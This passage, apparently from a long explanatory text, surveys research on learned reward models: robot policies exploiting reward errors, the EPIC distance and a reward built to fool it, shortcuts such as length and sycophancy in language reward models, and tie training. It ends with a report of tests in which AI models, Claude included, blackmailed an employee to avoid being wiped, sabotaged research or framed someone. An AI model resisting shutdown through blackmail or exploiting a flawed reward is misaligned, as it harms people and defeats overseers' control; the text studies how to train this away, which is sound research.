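The spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter to the person, though the network used it in the wrong way. In Reacher, the network relied on an irrelevant feature, the speed of the arm's joints. Joint speed was slightly correlated with true reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The effect was too small to matter in the training data, where speeds varied little, but the policy folded the arm and spun it at far higher speeds. The learned reward had correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below successful ones, but it gave a very high score to a folded arm that was spinning.

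### Which conditions made the rewards worse

**Distractor features.** In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input.

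**Network size.** Larger reward models did not reliably lead to better policies. Policy performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks did worse.

**Label noise.** Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect rater. One followed the Bradley-Terry model, so it sometimes mislabelled close pairs, which affected 2.9% of the labels in the largest dataset. The reward models' accuracy stayed high, but the policies trained on them became much worse. A reward model with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than one trained on less data that reached 0.985.

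With unlimited data, this kind of noise would have been useful, but here the simulated rater judged each pair only once, so a wrong label looked the same as a correct one.

**Hidden features.** In another version of Feeding, the learner could not observe the food. The policy trained on the learned reward had a success rate of 0.040, compared with 0.973 when the learner had full information. (The rate in the main experiment was 0.603.) The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward reached 0.990 without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the right reward but not to do the task.

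**Complex features.** In Itch Scratching, a successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right place, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact, and not press too hard. The network had all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but using more data, using larger networks and removing distractors did not produce a policy that scratched. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a "scratched" input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. They suspect that networks learn correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory more easily than a relationship between many variables that matter only at certain moments.

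### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

These failures came to light only after a policy had trained on the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a way to compare a learned reward with the true one directly, called EPIC. It has to ignore differences that never affect which policy is best, including potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward with

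$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping raises the reward for entering $s'$, it lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

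$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change a correlation, so scale does not affect the distance either.

The result depends on which transitions are in the sample. Suppose, ignoring the adjustment for shaping, that one reward is 1 for lifting a large box, another is 1 for lifting a red box, and both are 0 otherwise.

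| Boxes in the sample, in equal numbers | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Large red, small blue | 1 | 0 |
| All four combinations of size and colour | 0 | 0.71 |
| Large blue, small red | −1 | 1 |

*STARC* (2023) gives a geometric explanation. EPIC treats each adjusted reward as a list of numbers, one per transition. It multiplies each number by the square root of the transition's probability in the sample and then measures the angle between the two lists, so a transition with probability 0 has no effect on the angle.

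Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return one loses by optimising the learned reward. The loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward. $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either optimal policy as it is in the sample. If the policy spends half its time in a state that makes up a two-thousandth of the sample, $K$ is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is almost worthless. If the sample omits the state, there is no guarantee.

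They also built a reward called Mirage to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward of a maze task except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's trajectories and 0.017 when measured on random movements. Both distances were smaller than those for a reward learned from comparisons, which trained good policies. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. The problem showed up only when the distance was measured on a mixture of expert and random movements, which got round the maze's wall and then strayed from the goal. The distance was then 0.40.

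Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in their own rewards when they computed EPIC distances on the states in the reward model's training data and on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning. On the training data, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 compared with 0.233). On the states from reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.707 compared with 0.598), and 0.707 is the distance between two uncorrelated rewards. The comparison between noisy and error-free labels reversed in the same way, but all four distances in that comparison correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97, so the result is weak evidence. When the learner could not observe the food, the distance was already 0.684 on the training data, compared with 0.165 with full information, so in this case the EPIC distance would have been an advance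 warning.

EPIC needs the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest that engineers could instead compare reward models trained in different ways and trust those that agree. But models that learned from the same room could agree because they all rely on redness.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

The bad policies earned their high scores in states unlike the training data, so one possible fix is to penalise a policy for visiting such states. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from a policy's states and actions, and used it to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. They tried four multiples between 0.01 and 10, but none helped, and performance became even worse. They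 had trained the classifier in advance and did not update it, and they think the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that penalties improved results in five other environments. It compares penalising changes in the probability of each action with penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The second penalty worked better throughout, because in a long task a small change in behaviour can lead to very different states. In a simulation of blood sugar control, for example, policies with similar action probabilities produced very different glucose levels.

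The measure of difference also affected the results, and the chi-squared divergence often did better than KL. Suppose the original policy spends 0.1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends half its time there. The KL divergence is then about 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence about 249. If the state were ten times rarer under the original policy, KL would rise only to 3.9, but chi-squared would rise to about 2,500. A large false reward in a rare state can therefore outweigh a fixed KL penalty more easily. Tien and colleagues had used a KL estimate to penalise visits to states, so their failure may be due more to the choice of divergence and the fixed classifier than to the idea of a penalty.

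### Whether more data solves the problem

Tien and colleagues repeated the main experiment with smaller datasets. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on the learned reward.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Feeding | 0.057 | 0.437 | 0.603 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

More data helped a lot in Feeding but very little in the other two tasks. But all the datasets came from the same procedure, so the larger ones mostly added more trajectories of the same kinds.

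Chen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from more data in their grid worlds, such as the one where calm water in a glass goes along with reaching the goal. When they gave the standard method 900 comparisons, six times the 150 their own method started with, some runs still learned the wrong reward. With 1,500 comparisons, its results varied as little between runs as those of their own method. Some of their recordings came from an almost random policy, so the data contained rare evidence against the spurious feature, and more data supplied more of it.

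Choosing the comparisons deliberately helped less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues tested two selection methods, volume removal and information gain, and often found no statistically significant difference between either method and random selection. In a test with 25 runs per method, information gain and random selection each failed six times.

IMPEC, the paper's own method, failed twice. The difference between two failures and six has a p-value of 0.08, so it could be chance. IMPEC uses information gain to pick one recording at a time, which the person compares with others until it has a place in a ranked list. If the new recording beats the fifth on the list, it must also beat everything below the fifth, so each answer supplies further comparisons without more questions. This relies on consistent answers, since one mistake can put a recording in the wrong place and create many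 wrong comparisons. Like the other methods tested, IMPEC chooses among existing recordings, so the person is never asked about a situation that none of them contains.

### Whether feedback during training solves the problem

A stronger objection to Tien and colleagues' main experiment is that they collected all the comparisons before training any policy on the reward. If someone had seen the robot move the spoon behind the person's head, one comparison would have shown that this was wrong. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting the reward model.

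Tien and colleagues tested this in an appendix that they describe as preliminary. They took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one of them, updated the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The policies were still poor, even though accuracy on test pairs remained very high. The procedure only adjusted a reward model and a policy that had already gone wrong, which may partly explain why the result differs from that of Christiano and colleagues.

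A learned reward may be wrong even when feedback during training produces a good policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward can work for the policy trained alongside it and then fail to train a new policy from scratch. Gleave and colleagues had seen this in their maze with two rewards learned from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside these rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as with the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were probably accurate for the moves that the first policies made, but a new policy starts with different moves. This may not matter to someone who only wants to keep the first policy, but McKinney and colleagues recommend training a new policy as a standard test of the reward.

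### Simulated raters and small networks

Using real people instead of simulated raters would not have prevented the failures in the main experiment, because a person who wanted exactly what the true reward measures and never made a mistake would have given the same 52,326 answers. The results on label noise are less certain to carry over to real people, whose mistakes might not resemble the simulated ones. Preference learning from simulated raters can also succeed. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, a reward learned from such comparisons trained good policies even after they moved the wall.

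Network size is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The main reward model of Tien and colleagues had two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units, and took a list of measurements as input. Their larger networks were still tiny by current standards, and none of the networks had trained on other data first. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) tested imitation methods that start with more knowledge, including ones that detect familiar objects or use vision-language models pretrained on large datasets. A robot had to pick up a coffee cup that stood next to a bowl in the demonstrations. Robots trained with these methods could learn to focus on the bowl, and then could not make coffee when someone took the bowl away. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues still found reward models relying on distractor features when they swapped the colours of objects in robot tasks.

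## What reward models for language learn from human preferences

Reward models that score chatbot answers usually start from pretrained language models, so they can use many more features than the small networks in the robot experiments. But the comparisons are just as ambiguous, because two answers to the same question can differ in accuracy, length, tone, layout and much else.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early findings. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, persists in models trained with human feedback. The first finding does not explain why reward models favour longer answers.

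### Biased labels or a shortcut

A reward model may favour long answers because the raters do. The labels are then biased, and the model has learned them accurately. Or the raters may care only about content, and the longer answers in the data usually had more of it. In that case the model has learned a shortcut, like the robot arm's reward for redness. The two kinds of model can do equally well on held-out comparisons, but they need different remedies. More labels from the same raters would only reinforce a bias the raters have, but could correct a shortcut if they covered pairs in which the longer answer didn't have more content.

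Researchers can construct such pairs by editing one feature of an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer with more of a feature, such as jargon, at roughly the same length. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, the language model then rewrites the new version to produce a new baseline, and the test compares the two rewritten answers. People judge 100 of these pairs for each feature. The skew rate is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how much the reward model disagrees with the majority of people.

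A high skew rate alone could mean either that the labels are biased or that the reward model has learned a shortcut. Comparing the reward model with the raters distinguishes the two, and comparing the raters with experts shows whether the raters' preference is a mistake. The table uses invented numbers for how often the reward model, the raters and the experts prefer the edited answer.

| Reward model | Raters | Experts | Likely explanation |
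|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The feature makes the answer better |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | The labels are biased, and the model learned them faithfully |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | The model took a shortcut |

The raters in this test should come from the same group as those who labelled the training data, because groups differ in what they like. The experts need enough time to check the facts, or a confident tone may mislead them too. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on each percentage is up to 10 points, so the test can distinguish 80% from 50% but not 55% from 50%.

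Researchers can also test whether the labels cause the bias by correcting them on a group of comparisons and retraining the model. If the bias then disappears, the labels are at least part of the cause.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

Paired edits require somebody to name the feature first. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find features without naming them in advance. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input using only a few features at a time, learns 32 features of these differences and uses about four for each pair. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's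 chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers in every pair are formal, the labels cannot show whether people like formality. The way developers generate the answers therefore limits what a reward model can learn.

The table gives some results from four of the seven datasets the method was applied to: LMArena, where users vote between chatbots; HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants; Community Alignment, in which one model wrote answers with deliberately diverse values; and comparisons from Reddit.

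| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

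The features capture much, but not all, of what a reward model can predict. They scored 0.672 at predicting choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a fine-tuned reward model scored 0.766. Movva and colleagues also checked the features against 5,000 explanations written by Community Alignment raters. At least one of the four features active in a pair matched the rater's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

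These are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and the sustainability result shows why that matters. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. The examples suggest instead that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn the shortcut of penalising sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask how to reduce waste.

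LMArena votes on refusals look like biased labels. In comparisons where the refusal feature was strong, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe material, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original votes, and it learned this preference. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the benchmark.

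Developers often mix preference datasets, and the preferences in them can conflict. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Because one group may want a feature that another finds a nuisance, describing a dataset is more useful before it is mixed with others than afterwards.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start by having a language model suggest why someone might choose each option and group its suggestions into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. A preference model then learns only along those dimensions. In two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this predicted held-out choices better than restricting the model to random dimensions. However, the named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between chatbot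 answers, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The restriction can also hide bias in the labels. If raters favour long answers but the language model never suggests length as a reason, the preference model may lose the evidence of that preference.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short set of written principles, which can also reveal biases in the labels. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences and detected the unsafe votes on LMArena that the written principles missed.

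### Whether more comparisons remove a shortcut

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that a language model can keep relying on a spurious feature even with unlimited data. They study direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model. Their proof assumes that scores are weighted sums of features and that score differences are small. With one feature for quality, $q$, and one for length, $\ell$, their result for the weight on length simplifies to

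$$w_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_\ell - \Sigma_{q\ell}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\,\Sigma_{\ell\ell} - \Sigma_{q\ell}^2}$$

Here $\mu_q$ and $\mu_\ell$ are the average amounts by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in quality and length. $\Sigma_{qq}$ and $\Sigma_{\ell\ell}$ are the averages of the squares of those differences, and $\Sigma_{q\ell}$ is the average of their product. As before, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model.

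The weight is zero only if $\mu_\ell/\mu_q = \Sigma_{q\ell}/\Sigma_{qq}$, which means that preferred answers are longer by exactly as much as their higher quality predicts. In Moya and colleagues' approximation, this happens when raters judge by quality alone, follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner measures all of the quality they respond to, though Moya and colleagues treat it as a rare coincidence. Unlimited data would then remove the shortcut. The theorem matters when something else connects length to the labels. Since Moya and colleagues assume that raters do not respond to length, the connection must come from how the data were assembled or from quality that the learner measures badly.

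In practice, the learner seems likely to measure quality poorly. Suppose its measurement of an answer's quality is half noise, and length is an equally noisy sign of quality, with independent errors. With unlimited data, the learner gives length and its own measurement equal weight, which is the best way to combine them as long as length keeps tracking quality. If people start using the model for tasks where long answers are mostly padding, the weight on length becomes harmful, and more data of the old kind will not change that weight.

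### How ties reduce the weight on length

A tie is a pair of answers of equal quality that differ in some other way. Suppose two answers have the same content, one is longer by $d$, and the label gives each half a win. If $m$ is the difference between their scores, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

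The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1, and 1.13 when they differ by 2. Only length separates the answers, so $m = w_\ell d$, and the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_\ell} = \frac{d}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{w_\ell d}{2}\right)$$

The slope has the same sign as the weight, so training on the tie moves the weight towards zero. The weight on quality does not appear in the formula, so the tie itself does not change that weight.

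Ordinary comparisons are still needed to set the weight on quality. If the better answer is always one unit higher in quality and one unit longer, these comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, as with size and colour. Once ties between answers that differ only in length bring the weight on length to 0, the weight on quality must equal the whole sum. The equivalent for the robot arm would be to show it a large red box and a large blue one and label them equally good.

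Moya and colleagues call this tie training and pick the winner of each tie at random. Over many ties, this gives the same average loss as the half-and-half label, and it works with existing training code. They note that RRM, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, uses soft labels for neutral pairs when training reward models. In a related 2025 method, Kim and colleagues add counterfactual pairs to the training data to reduce length bias.

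When a pair is labeled at random to mark a tie, the label reflects the judgment of whoever decided that the two answers were equally good, not the raters' preferences. Ties can therefore also override biased labels. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the model would learn from their labels to score the longer answer 0.85 higher, while ties pull that difference towards 0. Developers who want to correct only shortcuts should ask raters to label the edited pairs, but they can assign the ties themselves if they want to stop rewarding length whatever the raters think.

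Moya and colleagues also calculate how far a given number of ties reduces the weights on spurious features. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons, and those features have variance $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties, the size of the weights falls to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its original value. For example, if a quarter of the pairs are ties and the features vary five times as much in them, at most 37.5% remains. The formula assumes that the spurious features all vary equally and independently, which real features rarely do.

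The main test with a language model used invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated with quality in training but did not affect it. The table shows accuracy at choosing the better hotel when that correlation held, disappeared or reversed.

| Training data | Same correlation | Weakened correlation | Reversed correlation |
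|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Ordinary comparisons and ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Training with ties did not hurt performance in familiar conditions and improved it a great deal when the correlation reversed. Oddly, the model trained with ties did better with a reversed correlation than with a weakened one, though leftover reliance on the irrelevant details should have the opposite effect. The test sets may differ in difficulty, so comparisons within a column are safer than those between columns.

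In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied pairs to the training data could reduce performance on translation and summarisation. They avoided this loss by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with two older models that give a tie its own probability, which let them label ties explicitly in the data.

### Choosing which ties to use

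Some ties are more useful than others. If a model already gives both answers the same score, the slope of the loss is zero, so training on that tie doesn't change the model. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore proposes training a model on ordinary comparisons first, then picking the ties whose answers it scores most unequally. Picking them only requires running the model on each answer.

The paper also derives a rule that takes more computation and estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on spurious features. The estimate can be negative because when a tie lowers the weight on one spurious feature, the ordinary comparisons cause the other weights to readjust, which can raise overall reliance. In a simulation with known features, the estimates matched the direction of the actual change for 99.8% of ties.

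Two experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. One was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the safe answer to a question was always the preferred one. The researchers inserted emojis so that safe answers usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had every emoji removed. The table gives accuracy with the correlation reversed, after training with 500 ties.

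| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the most unequal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Choosing by unequal scores did about as well as the resource-intensive rule on hotels and better on emojis. For hotels, 300 chosen ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. The emoji result is less impressive because the model still got almost a third of the test pairs wrong.

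The selection rule could do harm outside these constructed tasks. The researchers made the ties themselves, so they knew that the changed details had no effect on quality. With ordinary chatbot answers, a large difference in score may mean that one answer is better and somebody labelled the pair a tie by mistake. The rule would then favour those mislabelled pairs. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

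### Penalising shortcuts in the loss

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the loss instead of adding pairs. They first measure several possible shortcuts in each answer. A simple program counts its length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. They then train the reward model $r$ with the loss

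$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_i - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \rho_j^2$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers in pair $i$. $K_i$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they are very different. Subtracting it makes the model need a larger score difference on similar pairs, so those pairs influence training more. The second term penalises any correlation $\rho_j$ between the reward and shortcut $j$ within a batch of answers. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, which changes the influence of a pair by less than 11%, so the correlation penalty probably does most of the work.

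The new reward model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. A Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same language model scored 84.7%, and the best of the other methods compared scored 87.0%. RM-Bench is a harder benchmark, in which subtle changes of content and style can mislead a model that relies on shortcuts. The new model averaged 71.0% there, the highest of 13 reward models, and the next best averaged 70.1%.

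The new model's average score doesn't show how poorly it did on the most difficult part of RM-Bench. It got only 46.9% of those pairs right, and ten of the 13 models scored below 50%. Guessing would get half of them right, so something in the answers must have misled most of these models. The best score on this part was 53.0%, from a model with a lower average. Ye and colleagues also report that their reward had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, whereas the standard model's reward correlated strongly with length. Evidently, a model whose reward has almost no correlation with misleading cues across many answers can still choose badly when those cues are strong.

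### When the longer answer is better

A longer answer is sometimes better because it says more, so penalising the correlation between reward and length can penalise a correct reward. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would still incur a penalty of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ times $\lambda_2$. Ye and colleagues make the problem worse by including creativity and helpfulness in their list of shortcuts, even though helpfulness is a large part of what raters are supposed to reward. The model's good benchmark scores suggest that the penalty was too weak to do much damage, but they do not justify treating helpfulness as a shortcut.

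Ties are more precise, provided the longer answer adds only padding. The model can still reward an extra fact, because no tie pairs an answer that includes the fact with one that omits it. If someone made ties by deleting paragraphs at random, the model would learn that the deleted content was worthless.

Even correct ties can reduce accuracy if the model reads content poorly. In the earlier example, the model's reading of quality was half noise, and length was an equally good sign. Together, the two explain two thirds of the variation in quality, but the model's reading alone explains only half. Removing the weight on length therefore makes the model less accurate wherever length still tracks quality, though it protects the model where length does not. The hotel experiment avoids most of this loss because each hotel's profile states its price, distance and rating. Chatbot answers rarely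 come with such a list, so ties may reduce accuracy on them even though they did not on hotels.

Ties also depend on somebody recognising equal quality. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, one commenter objected that developers cannot observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful checking. The reply was that although ties cannot take a model beyond that careful judgement, they would still reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance. If the careful checkers are themselves slightly impressed by confidence, they will sometimes call a confident answer with a small error equal to a hesitant answer without one, and training on that pair teaches the model to treat confidence as making up for a small error.

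## What demonstrations teach a pretrained language model

The networks in the robot experiments mostly started from random weights, so what they relied on came from the training data and the learning algorithm. A language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text before it sees any demonstrations of how an assistant should answer. Predicting that text well requires features that distinguish a careful writer from a careless one, and a doctor's lines from a villain's. When developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, they are partly selecting among features and characters it already has. Which ones they select depends on the examples and on how likely the model was to produce each character before fine-tuning.

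### Two motives behind the same demonstrations

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a language-model setup similar to the room with two boxes. The model plays a dispatcher who must choose one of five ships for a trade route. It could choose by profit or by a seven-clause charter, and in the ambiguous demonstrations both lead to the same ship.

Before the demonstrations, one copy of the model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. This stage between pretraining and fine-tuning is called midtraining. Both copies then learned from the same number of demonstrations, 8,192, which fitted either motive. The earlier documents determined which motive each copy learned. On new routes where the two motives called for different ships,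 the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the dispatcher acted against the documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first copy, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The ambiguous demonstrations don't show which motive matters, so those 164 were the only direct evidence about conflicts, and all of them favored acting against the documents. Baines and colleagues take the drops as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but a good learner should change its behavior given that evidence. The result is still bad news for a developer whose data contain a few mistakes, especially since the charter-trained models with and without the 2% discussed and endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it.

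The documents helped less with rules that weren't demonstrated. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Part of that gain came from worked examples in the documents, since it shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of those two clauses with plain descriptions.

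### Whether fine-tuning teaches only style

*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, an early view that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 varied prompts with responses in one consistent style, and a model fine-tuned on them followed instructions well.

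In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra and colleagues objected that such experiments mostly test conversation, where a change of style can greatly improve results. Performance on many other tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, which they take as evidence that the hypothesis is incomplete. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate and measure the superficial part of what fine-tuning teaches. That part accounted for much of what fine-tuning achieved, particularly in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

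Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a length. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that performance using the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

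The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the formula measures all three on the same scale. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that need a long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found 151-kilobyte programs that adapted models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of these tasks.

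They also compared checkpoints from before and after the developers' own fine-tuning. The pretrained models could already perform strongly, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After fine-tuning, far shorter programs reached the same performance. Both camps were therefore partly right, since pretraining supplies the ability and fine-tuning can make it much easier to reach.

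A short program can also make a large difference to behavior. If a model could play a million characters, 20 bits would be enough to specify one. Choosing between the charter and profit takes a single bit, and that choice determines what the dispatcher does whenever the two conflict.

### Training Claude to decline a temptation

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away.

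Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of an assistant using tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the test the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and continued it the way such stories about AI tend to go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

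The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. To demonstrate the right behaviour, they generated scenarios similar to these three tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning the model on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misaligned choices across the tests only from 22% to 15%.

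The researchers then generated new replies with an extra instruction in the prompt. The best version of this instruction described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to people. The researchers removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. The new replies discussed ethics and values more, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

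The most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", looked quite different from the tests. In it, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to shut down without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests allowing fast automatic responses only where they are easy to reverse.

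| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, replies sampled with the best instruction | about 3% |
| A larger version of that set, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the step that rewrites the prompts | 2% |
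| Difficult advice without the step that rewrites the replies | 19% |

The last row concerns how the advice data were made. Claude, instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, wrote a first reply. A second copy of Claude then read the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this rewriting step, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

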